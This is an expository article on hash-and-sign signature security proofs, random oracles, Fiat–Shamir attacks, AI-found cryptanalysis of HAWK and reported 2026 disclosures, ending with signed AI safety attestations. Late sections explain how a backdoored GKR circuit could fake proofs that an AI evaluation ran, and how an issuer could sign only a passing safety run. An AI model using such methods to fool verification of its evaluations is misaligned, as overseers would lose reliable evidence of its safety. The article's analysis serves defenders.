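In 2002 Coron argued that no reduction from inverting f could do substantially better. Suppose an efficient reduction R inverts f by using a forger and loses much less than a factor of q_s. One can then run R with a fake forger that cannot forge signatures. The fake forger requests signatures on several messages, which R has to supply. It then resets R to its state before those requests and presents one of the signatures as its forgery. The signature counts as a forgery because the reset erased R's record of signing that message.

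With the full-domain hash, each message has exactly one valid signature, so a real forger would have produced the same string as the fake one. R therefore runs as it would with a real forger and inverts f. Together, R and the fake forger form an efficient program that inverts f without a real forger, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard to invert.

Ten years later Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in this argument. Coron had assumed, without saying so, that R gives the forger a genuine public key. But R creates the key, and it might use a fake one under which f is not one-to-one. A message could then have many valid signatures. A genuine forger might return a different signature from the one R had supplied, and R might need that difference to succeed. The fake forger can only return R's own signature, which may be useless to R.

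Coron acknowledged the gap. His result still holds if the trapdoor permutation is certified, meaning that anyone can efficiently check from the public key that the function is one-to-one. Nobody knows how to check this efficiently for RSA unless the exponent e is a prime larger than N, and signers normally use a small exponent such as 65,537.

Kakvi and Kiltz then used fake keys to give a tight proof. In a genuine RSA key, e has no common factor with (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the secret primes. In their fake keys, e divides that product. For the toy modulus, 61 × 53, the product is 60 × 52 = 3120. The exponent 17 works normally because it shares no factor with 3120. The exponent 13 divides 3120, so 13 different numbers give the same result when raised to the 13th power (leaving aside multiples of 61 and 53). The Φ-Hiding assumption, introduced by Cachin, Micali and Stadler in 1999,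 is roughly that nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of key apart when e is small compared with N.

The reduction programs the oracle with f(sᵢ) for every message, so it can sign all of them and has no k to guess. Suppose F then forges a signature on some message. Under a genuine key, the forgery must match the signature that the reduction has stored for that message. Under a fake key with e = 65,537, many other signatures are valid, and F has almost no chance of producing the stored one. Two different signatures on the same digest would reveal that the key is fake. If F instead stopped forging under a fake key, that would also reveal that the key is fake.

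This proof assumes Φ-Hiding, which is a stronger assumption than the hardness of inverting RSA. Kakvi and Kiltz report that, for the parameters of interest, no known algorithm breaks Φ-Hiding without first factoring N. They take this as justification for the shorter keys people already use, at least when e is below about N^(1/4). They leave open whether a tight proof exists for exponents between N^(1/4) and N.

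### What PSS changes

Bellare and Rogaway avoided the loss in another way, by adding randomness to the signature. In a simplified version of their scheme, the signer picks a fresh random string called a salt, hashes it together with the message and applies f⁻¹ to the digest. PSS also packs the salt into the padded number, so the verifier can recover it and the signature stays the same length.

The inverter no longer has to decide in advance which messages it can sign. It can plant y, multiplied by a fresh r^e each time, in the answer to each of F's hash queries. When F requests a signature on m, the inverter picks a new salt and a random s and declares f(s) to be the hash of m with that salt. It fails only if F has already queried that pair. With 256-bit salts, 2^60 hash queries and 2^30 signatures, the probability of this is at most 2^90/2^256 = 2^-166. Any forgery with a new salt yields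 the inverse of y, so the bound stays close to the original 2^-112.

Coron later showed that log₂(q_s) bits of salt, or 30 bits in this example, are enough for a tight proof. He also argued that a shorter salt would not be enough, but that argument has the same gap as his result for the full-domain hash. Kakvi and Kiltz note that Goh and colleagues needed only one bit in a variant of the full-domain hash. Their signer picks a random bit for each message and reuses it if it signs that message again. For each message, the inverter prepares a signature with one value of the bit and plants y under the other. F can't tell which value is which, so a forgery on a new message is useful about half the time.

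All these proofs still program the oracle, so the salt removes most of the numerical loss but not the need for an idealised hash.

### Signing with lattices

A large quantum computer would break RSA, but cryptographers have carried the same pattern over to lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan published the standard construction, known as GPV, in 2008. The public key is a matrix A, and the function maps a short vector s, meaning one with small integer entries, to A·s mod q, where q is now a fixed modulus. Many short vectors map to the same output. The secret key is a trapdoor that lets the signer find a short vector that maps to any given target. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a target and publishes such a vector.

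The signer has to choose that vector in a way that doesn't leak the secret key. In earlier lattice schemes, the distribution of signatures depended on the key, and in 2006 Nguyen and Regev recovered an NTRUSign key from about 400 signatures. A GPV signer draws the vector from a bell-shaped distribution that doesn't depend on the trapdoor. The proof also relies on this independence, because it lets the reduction draw a short sᵢ from the same distribution and program H(mᵢ) to be A·sᵢ mod q, which is nearly uniform. The reduction can then sign every message without the trapdoor.

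If a forger produces another short vector s\* for the same target, s\* and sᵢ form a collision. Their difference s\* − sᵢ is a short non-zero vector that A maps to zero, and finding such vectors is a standard hard lattice problem. As in the tight proof for RSA, the reduction involves no guessing. It requires that the signer never publish two different vectors for the same digest, because those would give an attacker the collision.

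Falcon, which NIST selected for standardisation under the name FN-DSA, follows the GPV pattern but uses a more compact kind of lattice. It hashes a 320-bit random salt with the message, so signing the same message twice almost certainly gives two different targets. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, identifies the NTRU problem as the hard problem on which Falcon's security depends.

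### When the attacker has a quantum computer

Anyone with a quantum computer could run SHA-256 on a superposition, a quantum state that combines many inputs. A realistic model must therefore let the attacker query the random oracle in superposition too. Boneh and colleagues defined this quantum random oracle model in 2011. The honest signer still runs on an ordinary computer and signs one ordinary message at a time.

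Quantum queries interfere with the first steps of the reduction for the full-domain hash. A single query may involve every possible message, so there is no k-th message whose hash the inverter can set to y, and the inverter has to fix the whole function before F starts. The inverter also can't keep a list of queries, because reading a quantum query generally disturbs it, which F might detect.

The GPV proof adapts well to this. The reduction can use a secret random-looking function to derive a short vector s_m from each message m, and set H(m) = A·s_m mod q for all messages at once, so it needs no record of F's queries. When F outputs a forgery on m\*, the reduction recomputes its own vector for m\* and obtains the collision. Boneh and colleagues used this approach to prove GPV signatures secure in the quantum model.

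Zhandry repaired the proof for the full-domain hash in 2012 by planting the target on a small random fraction of all inputs, which F can detect only with limited probability. But if F succeeds with probability ε after q queries, the inverter succeeds with probability only on the order of ε²/q⁴. With 2^60 queries and an inversion probability of 2^-112, the resulting bound on ε is greater than 1, so the proof guarantees nothing. This has few practical consequences, since a quantum computer would break RSA anyway and nobody has a practical trapdoor permutation believed to resist quantum attacks.

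### An attack on HAWK

All these theorems bound the forger's chance of success in terms of how hard some mathematical problem is, so a better algorithm for that problem weakens the guarantee even if the hash function is perfect. In the earlier example, if the inversion probability rose from 2^-112 to 2^-70, Coron's bound would weaken from 2^-81 to 2^-39.

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, was weakened in this way in July 2026. Its signer also hashes the message first and then uses a secret trapdoor on the result. HAWK was a third-round candidate in NIST's search for additional signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had withstood two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly US$100,000. A researcher who was not a lattice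 specialist supervised the model but gave little technical direction.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a simple lattice that the designer has disguised by a change of coordinates. Earlier work had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but not whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. The model found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

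HAWK-256 is a challenge version for researchers to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would make it much less appealing. SC Media reported on 29 July that HAWK was still a candidate, but *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that it has left the competition.

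The attack computes the secret key from the public key without using the hash function, so it would work just as well if HAWK used a true random oracle. Anthropic also mentions improvements of less than a factor of ten in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon, but SHA-1 was already broken, and the company reports nothing comparable for SHA-256 or SHA-3.

### The December 2026 disclosures

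Two easily confused sets of findings became public within a few days. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, the kind used in ML-DSA and FN-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm's advantage appears only as the lattice's structured components become very large. The algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack even the smallest versions of the current standards, much more than older attacks need. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Ryan concludes that the result breaks neither ML-DSA nor FN-DSA, though cryptographers should reassess the strength of both schemes' keys.

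The other findings are secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had presented the NSA's warning as a response to those papers.

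None of these statements specifies which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are or what an attack would cost. The two companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact timeline of the discoveries. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to refer to the published lattice work and doesn't appear to address the secret findings.

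The NSA's advisory to operators of national security systems lists algorithms to look for in an inventory, without saying that any of them is broken. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes EdDSA, the family that contains Ed25519, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. The advisory also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda infers that someone has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

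*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes posts in which Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. The most specific claim is a rumour, repeated in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), that a new algorithm has reduced the bits of security in an elliptic-curve key from half the key's length to a third. A 256-bit key would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook roughly estimates that breaking one would cost between US$10 million and US$1 billion.

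If the rumour is true, the standard 256-bit versions of ECDSA and Ed25519 are weaker than their users thought. The idealisation that failed would be the elliptic-curve group in Brown's proof for ECDSA, not the random oracle. Finding a 256-bit secret key in that idealised group takes about 2^128 steps, so an algorithm that needed only 2^85 would have to exploit something about the actual curves that the idealised group leaves out.

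Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 findings bears on the random-oracle assumption, and Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement gives indirect evidence that the secret ones don't. The companies say their findings do not affect SLH-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard whose security depends entirely on hash functions from the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families. A serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected SLH-DSA too.

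## Can a real hash function replace the random oracle?

No real hash function can safely replace the random oracle in every scheme. Cryptographers have built artificial signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but forgeable with any real hash function in its place. Nobody has found such a forgery for the full-domain hash, but nobody has proved that a practical hash function prevents one either. Other signature schemes have proofs that need no random oracle, but they are less efficient or rely on stronger assumptions.

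### Schemes that every real hash function breaks

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, looked for a definition of a hash function that could replace the random oracle in any scheme. A single fixed function can't do this. Suppose a signer publishes the secret key whenever the oracle's answer on a message equals the message's SHA-256 digest. With a random oracle, a match has probability 2^-256 per message, so the rule does no harm. If SHA-256 replaces the oracle, the two values always match, and the first signature request reveals the key.

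A designer could avoid that trap by choosing another hash function. Canetti and colleagues therefore considered families of functions. The signer draws a random public seed s when generating the keys, and s selects one function f_s from the family. They asked whether any family could have a property they called correlation intractability.

A relation between inputs and outputs is evasive if nobody who queries a random oracle can feasibly find an input that, paired with the oracle's answer, satisfies the relation. "The output is all zeros" is evasive if outputs are long, but "the output starts with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it. A family of hash functions f_s is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, nobody who knows s can feasibly find an input that, paired with its hash under f_s, satisfies the relation.

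No family of functions meets this demand, modest as it looks. One counterexample is the relation that holds between x and y when y = f_x(x), the output of the function with seed x on input x. Only one y fits each x, and a random oracle returns that y with negligible probability, so the relation is evasive. But anyone who knows the hash function's seed s can choose x = s. The hash of s is then f_s(s), so the relation holds.

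The insecure signature scheme uses the same self-reference. It takes a secure scheme and changes how the signer treats a message m:

1. The signer reads m as a computer program and runs it with m itself as the input.
2. If the program's output equals the oracle's answer on m, the signer publishes the secret key.
3. Otherwise, the signer signs m as usual.

This is safe with a random oracle because nobody can write a program that predicts the oracle's answer on the program's own text. But a program can compute a real hash function, so the attacker submits one that does and receives the secret key. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, since the attacker can submit a program that computes the new one.

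An attacker's program might run longer than any limit the signer could fix in advance. Canetti and colleagues solved this problem by having the attacker attach a short proof that the program gives the required output. The signer can check the proof much faster than it could run the program.

The counterexample shows that a scheme can have a structural flaw despite a random-oracle proof, so an attack need not exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. Many cryptographers had believed otherwise. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes unnatural and claim nothing about schemes in use. Their construction needed messages long enough to contain a description of the hash function. *On the random-oracle methodology as applied to length-restricted signature schemes* (2003), by the same three cryptographers, extends the result to schemes that sign only short messages.

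Weaker versions of the property are achievable. Kobbi Nissim showed that a suitable family exists if the designer knows the evasive relation in advance, can check it efficiently and limits the length of the inputs. The seed is a long list of random strings, and the hash of x is the first string on the list that does not satisfy the relation with x. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring one family to work for every relation. Chen, Lombardi and colleagues describe in *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* how cryptographers have used this approach for some special protocols. They first isolate the property that the protocol needs, then use a standard lattice problem to build a hash function with that property.

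### What this means for the full-domain hash

A full-domain-hash signer never runs the message as a program, so the attack above does not apply. That leaves open whether someone could design a hash function, perhaps tailored to the trapdoor permutation f, and prove the signatures unforgeable without a random oracle.

In 2005 Dodis and colleagues ruled out all black-box proofs from general assumptions about f. In a black-box proof, the hash function and the reduction may evaluate f but can't use its code or algebraic structure. The result covers every assumption that a random permutation would satisfy, such as "f is hard to invert", unless the assumption lets an attacker have f inverted an unlimited number of times.

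The argument uses a hypothetical helper that forges signatures. Given the code of the hash function h and valid signatures on the messages 1 to t, where t is at least the length of that code in bits, the helper returns a signature on the message 0. A forger can get the t signatures from the real signer, but a reduction trying to invert the random permutation f has no signer and must produce them itself. To do so, it would have to invert f at h(1) to h(t), and it can invert f only at points it has already obtained by evaluating f. Describing t such points takes more than t bits, so the code of h is too short to make h(1) to h(t) all land on them. The helper therefore breaks the signature scheme without helping anyone invert f.

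The one exception is when computing h involves evaluating f on the signatures themselves, as in the earlier example H(m) = h(m)^e mod N, because the reduction could then supply the signatures. The helper rejects such functions, but signatures that use them can be forged without it, as in that example.

This result rules out one kind of proof but does not give an attack. Dodis and colleagues say they don't know how to show that RSA signatures are insecure when the hash function is SHA-1. A security proof might still use RSA's multiplicative structure, which a random permutation lacks.

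Dodis, Haitner and Tentes (2011), in *On the Instantiability of Hash-and-Sign RSA Signatures*, found that a real hash function can replace the random oracle in RSA full-domain hash signatures if the number of signatures is capped in advance. For any cap t, they constructed a hash function that makes the scheme unforgeable under the ordinary RSA assumption, provided the signer signs at most t messages. The hash function depends on the modulus N, and the length of its description grows with the square of t.

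They proved another impossibility result for an unlimited number of signatures, but it has three gaps. A proof could still exist if it inspects the forger's code, if the public exponent e is always composite (the usual one, 65,537, is prime), or if it uses some property of numbers modulo N other than how they multiply. They consider the last gap the most significant, but note that every known proof for RSA-type signatures uses no such property.

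In *Replacing a Random Oracle* (2014), Hohenberger, Sahai and Waters got around the barrier by hiding the hash function's code with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled program came from.

Their hash function is H(m) = f(F_K(m)), where F_K is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret key K. Published openly, this would be as insecure as the earlier example, because the signature on m is just F_K(m). The signer therefore publishes only a scrambled program for H. If a forger names the target message m\* in advance, the proof runs as follows:

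1. The reduction rewrites the program so that it contains H(m\*) as a fixed constant and a modified key that computes F_K everywhere except at m\*. The outputs are unchanged, so the forger can't detect the rewrite.
2. Without the full key, F_K(m\*) looks random. The reduction can therefore replace the constant with its own target y, the point at which it has to invert f.
3. It signs every other message m with F_K(m), and a forgery on m\* gives it the inverse of y.

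This does what programming the oracle did in the original proof, but with a program everyone can run. The helper argument no longer applies because an attacker can't see when the scrambled program evaluates f.

For a general trapdoor permutation, the proof gives only selective security, in which the attacker must choose the message to forge a signature on before seeing the public key. For RSA, Hohenberger and colleagues used the algebraic structure to prove full unforgeability. Each public key needs its own hash function, and they left open whether many keys could share one. Obfuscators have also been far too slow for everyday use. The result shows that some hash function can replace the oracle in this scheme, but it doesn't show that SHA-256 can.

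### Signatures with no random oracle

A designer who can change the signature scheme has more options. The 1988 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues that defined unforgeability also included a scheme with a proof in the standard model, which doesn't use random oracles. Later work showed that secure signatures can be built from any one-way function, but making them fast was difficult.

In 1999 Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin proposed a signature scheme that uses the digest as an exponent. The public key contains N and a number y, and the signature on m is a number s for which s^H(m) mod N = y. With the toy modulus 3233 and y = 2790, a message whose digest is 17 has the signature 65.

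Suppose first that the reduction starts with a list of the messages the forger will ask it to sign. It receives a number z and sets y = z^P mod N, where P is the product of those messages' digests. It can sign each message by raising z to the product of the other messages' digests. If the forged message's digest has no factor in common with P, the reduction can use simple arithmetic to compute a root of z from the forgery. An additional randomised hash removes the need for the list. The reduction never chooses the hash function's outputs, so the function can be a real one.

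The proof requires stronger assumptions. It relies on the strong RSA assumption, which is that nobody given N and z can find any root of z, even if they choose which root (other than the first). The hash function must also prevent an attacker from finding a digest that divides a product of other digests. For instance, if s is a signature on a message with digest 77, then s^11 is a valid signature on any message with digest 7. Ordinary collision resistance doesn't rule this out, so the digests have to be prime or very long.

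In the same year, Cramer and Shoup published a scheme that needs only a collision-resistant hash and the strong RSA assumption. Its signer generates a fresh prime for every signature. The signature consists of that prime and two numbers modulo N, so it is more than twice as long as a full-domain-hash signature with the same modulus. In 2009, Hohenberger and Waters built a scheme on the ordinary RSA assumption, but its signer and verifier have to find a prime for each bit of the digest.

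Boneh and Boyen (2007) built short signatures from elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation that lets the verifier check relations between hidden exponents. They assume that nobody given g, g^x, g^(x²), ..., g^(x^q) can produce a number c together with g^(1/(x+c)). The list must grow with the number of signatures the attacker may request, so using a key more requires a stronger assumption.

All known security proofs for full-domain hash with an arbitrary trapdoor permutation and a practical hash function treat the hash as a random oracle. Other signature schemes can be proved secure without this idealisation, but they often rely on a less familiar number-theoretic assumption, and it isn't obvious that this is safer than idealising the hash.

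### False proofs that a verifier accepts

Fiat–Shamir is a method that turns an interactive protocol into a single message by replacing the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the conversation so far. Schnorr signatures, Ed25519 and ML-DSA all get their challenges this way. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) constructed secure identification protocols that they had designed so that Fiat–Shamir would turn them into insecure signature schemes, whatever the hash function.

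*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a protocol that was not designed to fail. The protocol is based on GKR, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised to let a verifier check a large computation without repeating it. The parties write the computation as a circuit with layers of additions and multiplications. The prover claims that some secret input w makes the circuit output y, and sends a commitment, a short string that ties the prover to one w.

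The verifier then reduces the claimed output to one number. If the output is two values, a and b, the verifier picks a random r and calculates a + r(b − a), the value at r of the line that equals a at 0 and b at 1. The rest of the protocol checks only this number, working back through the circuit to w. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a false output almost never gives the right number at a random r. Under Fiat–Shamir, however, r is a hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment, and the prover chooses all three.

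The attackers built a circuit that computes r and outputs r and r − 1. The line through these values is r − X, which is zero at X = r. The prover claims that the circuit outputs 0 and 0, which must be false because the two outputs always differ by 1. The line through the claimed values is zero everywhere, so it agrees with the true line at r, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly from there.

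To compute r, the circuit needs its own digest, but writing the digest into the circuit would change the digest. The prover therefore supplies it as the secret input w. The attack always succeeds, whatever the hash function, provided the system accepts circuits deep enough to compute the hash function and the commitment.

Accepting only circuits that do something useful isn't enough to keep a user safe. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that they can take almost any circuit C, an input and a desired output y\*, and build a new circuit that gives the same output as C on every input. They can then produce an accepting proof that the new circuit outputs y\* on the chosen input, whether or not it does.

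The new circuit computes the true output y and passes it through a switch controlled by two numbers, γ and γ − 1. The switch outputs

(γ − (γ − 1)) × (y − y\*) + y\*,

which is always y, because the first bracket equals 1. The cheating prover claims that both control numbers were 0, which would make the output y\*. The circuit has set γ equal to the challenge that the verifier will use to check the control numbers, so the lie passes just as in the simpler attack.

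Testing can't expose this backdoor, because the two circuits always give the same outputs. Someone would have to inspect the circuit itself, and obfuscation could make that very hard. A zero-knowledge proof that an AI evaluation ran as stated would have the same weakness if it used this protocol. Banning circuits that contain the hash function wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a circuit that runs arbitrary programs can receive the hash function as part of its secret input.

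The attack has limits. Khovratovich and colleagues don't think it applies to very simple circuits with one standard form, and they know of no attack on systems where the prover commits to every intermediate value. Schnorr-type signatures prove one fixed statement, that the signer knows the secret key, so a forger has no circuit to choose.

### Repairs since the attack

The company Polyhedra added protections to its proof system, Expander, after Khovratovich and colleagues told it about the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest allowing only circuits that are too shallow to compute the hash function, but say it is an open question whether this is secure. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, object that this restriction is impractical because hash functions are meant to be fast and circuits are meant to be large, and a slower hash function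 would also slow down the verifier.

Their alternative, XFS, adds a puzzle, which the prover gets by hashing the first message. The prover solves the puzzle, then hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Checking a solution is quick, but finding one takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit can't compute the challenge unaided. The prover can't give it the solution as a secret input either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input.

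Arnon and Yogev proved XFS secure for three-message protocols in a model where the circuits themselves may query a random oracle. The theorem does not cover GKR, and contrived protocols that defeat XFS still exist.

In *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025) reviewed Longfellow, a GKR-based system from Google, and judged its defences adequate. Longfellow proves only a specific computation, uses a hash function more complex than the circuit, and adds a long run of zero bytes to the hash input so that the challenge requires more computation. Three of the four reviewers hold positions at Ligero, the company behind a proof system that Longfellow uses, and the fourth is Yogev, so they are not disinterested.

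A general repair may be impossible. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (2026) considers attackers limited to very shallow circuits. Under an assumption about collision-resistant hash functions, it proves that even against these attackers, every hash function fails for some protocol whose interactive version is secure against all efficient attackers.

### Length extension

SHA-512 also differs from a random oracle in a way that anyone can demonstrate. It processes a message in blocks, using a compression function to mix each block into an internal state, and outputs the final state as the digest. Someone who knows the digest of a secret followed by a message, and their combined length, can therefore resume the calculation from that state and add more blocks. This gives them the digest of a longer input that begins with the same secret, without their knowing the secret. A random oracle's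 outputs for the two inputs would be unrelated.

The difference has broken a simple method of authenticating messages, though not a signature scheme. Two parties who share a secret hash the secret followed by the message. This is secure with a random oracle, but an attacker can forge messages if the hash is MD5, SHA-256 or SHA-512. In 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used length extension to forge requests to the photo site Flickr, which used this method with MD5.

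Ed25519, the most popular version of EdDSA, comes close to the same mistake. The signer derives the secret number K for each signature by applying SHA-512 to a secret string followed by the message. But the signer never publishes the digest and uses only its remainder modulo a number about half as long, so an attacker doesn't get the full internal state.

Bellare, Davis and Di, in *Hardening Signature Schemes via Derive-then-Derandomize*, point out that an earlier security proof for EdDSA modelled SHA-512 as a random oracle, which length extension makes inappropriate. Their own proof still idealises the compression function, but this is a smaller component, and the approach fits SHA-512's real structure. The earlier proof could also only limit the chance of a forgery to about 2^-23, or one in eight million, for an attacker who makes 2^70 hash queries and runs for a comparable time. Bellare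 and colleagues show that EdDSA is almost exactly as hard to forge as Schnorr signatures, for which better bounds exist.

### How much is a random-oracle proof worth?

The three cryptographers who found the first counterexample disagreed on this, and their paper ends with three separate conclusions. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction, partly because the reduction no longer applies once a real hash function replaces the oracle. Goldreich thought a proof in the random oracle model could serve as a sanity check, which eliminates some bad designs but gives no evidence that the remaining ones are secure. Halevi thought the method was a useful engineering tool and much preferred standards with such proofs to standards without them.

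Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, the model's firmest defenders, argued in a 2015 retrospective that there is no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also gave examples of protocols that became less secure when designers changed them to avoid random oracles. No attack like that of Canetti and colleagues has broken a natural signature scheme, even though the full-domain hash has been public since 1993.

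The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote a series of blog posts on the 2025 attack, sees it as a warning because it removed the reassurance that only protocols designed to fail were at risk. Khovratovich and colleagues add that circuits that compute the Fiat–Shamir hash are common in practice, because some systems use one proof to verify another. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks.

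The malicious circuits are contrived, but an attacker who gets to supply the circuit can still use one. In the uninstantiable signature scheme and in the attack on GKR, an honest party runs a program written by the attacker, or checks a proof about one. A full-domain-hash or RSA-PSS signer only hashes the attacker's message and never interprets it as code. This difference explains why Koblitz and Menezes's argument is much stronger for signatures than for systems that prove arbitrary computations, though it doesn't prove that full-domain hash or RSA-PSS is secure with a real hash function.

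## What does a signed safety attestation assert?

A valid signature on a safety attestation shows only that someone used a particular key to sign it. It doesn't show that the system now in use is the one tested, or that the verdict was right. With any realistic figures, these two uncertainties far outweigh the risk of forgery.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, gives a general form for such statements in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025): "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Benchmark scores and safety verdicts both take this form. The paper separates them from claims about a model's exact contents or how someone produced it. CoSAI advises relying parties to decide whether they trust A, then check the signature, and only then believe the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, they can trust A less in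 future. The signature shows only that A made the claim, so a relying party's reason to believe it is their trust in A.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a hypothetical model called Heron-2 as downloadable files, and a testing laboratory has agreed to check whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

The laboratory first has to identify the system. A model usually comes as several files, which hold its weights (the numbers learned in training), its settings and the rules for splitting text into pieces. The laboratory hashes each file, lists the digests in a manifest and hashes the manifest to get one digest for the whole model. Hashing the files separately lets a computer process them in parallel and lets users who need only some files check just those. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and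 colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing such a manifest. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

Next the laboratory runs its automated evaluator, E. The evaluator sends Heron-2 2,000 dangerous requests and has a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful. The laboratory passes any model with at most 10 harmful answers. The judge labels 4 answers harmful, so the verdict is "passed".

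The laboratory then writes a record. A common format comes from in-toto, a project for signed statements about how people produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires a list of subjects with their digests and a label for the kind of claim. The claim itself goes in the predicate, whose contents depend on the kind of claim. The made-up record below borrows some predicate fields from SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains. It abbreviates the digests and uses short names where the real formats use web addresses as identifiers.

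```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "heron-2", "digest": {"sha256": "5e1c...a90f"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "safety-evaluation-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "evaluator": {"name": "refusal-test-3.1", "sha256": "b7d2...41c8"},
    "policy": {"name": "max-10-harmful", "sha256": "09fa...e35b"},
    "timeVerified": "2026-11-16T09:30:00Z",
    "logs": {"sha256": "c44e...7d10"},
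    "requests": 2000,
    "harmfulAnswers": 4,
    "verificationResult": "PASSED"
  }
}
```

The subject is the evaluated system x, and the last field is the verdict v. Software that follows the in-toto format matches subjects by digest alone, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match. A subject may have digests from several hash functions, and one match is enough. If the record also gave an MD5 digest, a relying party that still accepted MD5 could mistake a colliding file for the one tested. The issuer and the relying party therefore have to agree on which hash functions to accept.

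Before signing, the laboratory must turn the record into an exact sequence of bytes. An extra space or a different order of fields would change the digest without changing the meaning. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) gives rules for a similar record: sort the field names, leave out optional spaces, and write 1.0 as 1. A verifier must also reject any record in which a field name appears twice. Programs differ in which of the two values they use, so one could read "FAILED" and another "PASSED" under the same valid signature. CoSAI prefers to put the record in a simple envelope that holds both the signed bytes and the signature, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct the bytes.

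The laboratory then signs the bytes with Ed25519. The signature also covers the test logs, because the record contains their SHA-256 digest.

The relying party begins with a copy of the laboratory's public key from a source it already trusts. Chueayen's receipts include the public key, but a verifier that relied on the included copy would accept anyone's signature, because an impostor could include their own key. The relying party checks that the two keys match, that the fields are complete and that the signature is valid. It then hashes its own copy of Heron-2 and compares the result with the subject's digest. CoSAI recommends doing this immediately before loading the model, because someone could alter the files after an earlier check. Finally, it must decide whether this laboratory, this version of the evaluator and a test of this date are good enough for its purposes.

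### What a valid signature leaves open

A receipt in Chueayen's format records whether a system blocked a request to a language model or let it through, which is a simpler verdict than a safety evaluation's. Chueayen, who works at Aqta Technologies, submitted the format as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The draft is a work in progress, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Chueayen explicitly disclaims any assertion that a decision was "correct, safe, lawful, or free of model error". A valid receipt proves only that the holder of the private key attested to the fields in it.

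Several of those fields could be wrong and the signature would still be valid. The issuer fills in the time, so the signature doesn't prove when signing took place. It also doesn't prove that the named model ran. Anyone who later steals the key can issue backdated receipts that look the same as genuine ones.

Omissions are also a serious problem for safety tests. The laboratory could run its evaluation five times and sign only the run that Heron-2 passed, and every field in the record would still be accurate. An issuer can link each record to the one before it, which reveals later deletions but not failed runs that never entered the chain. As Chueayen points out, detecting an omission requires a record that the issuer does not control.

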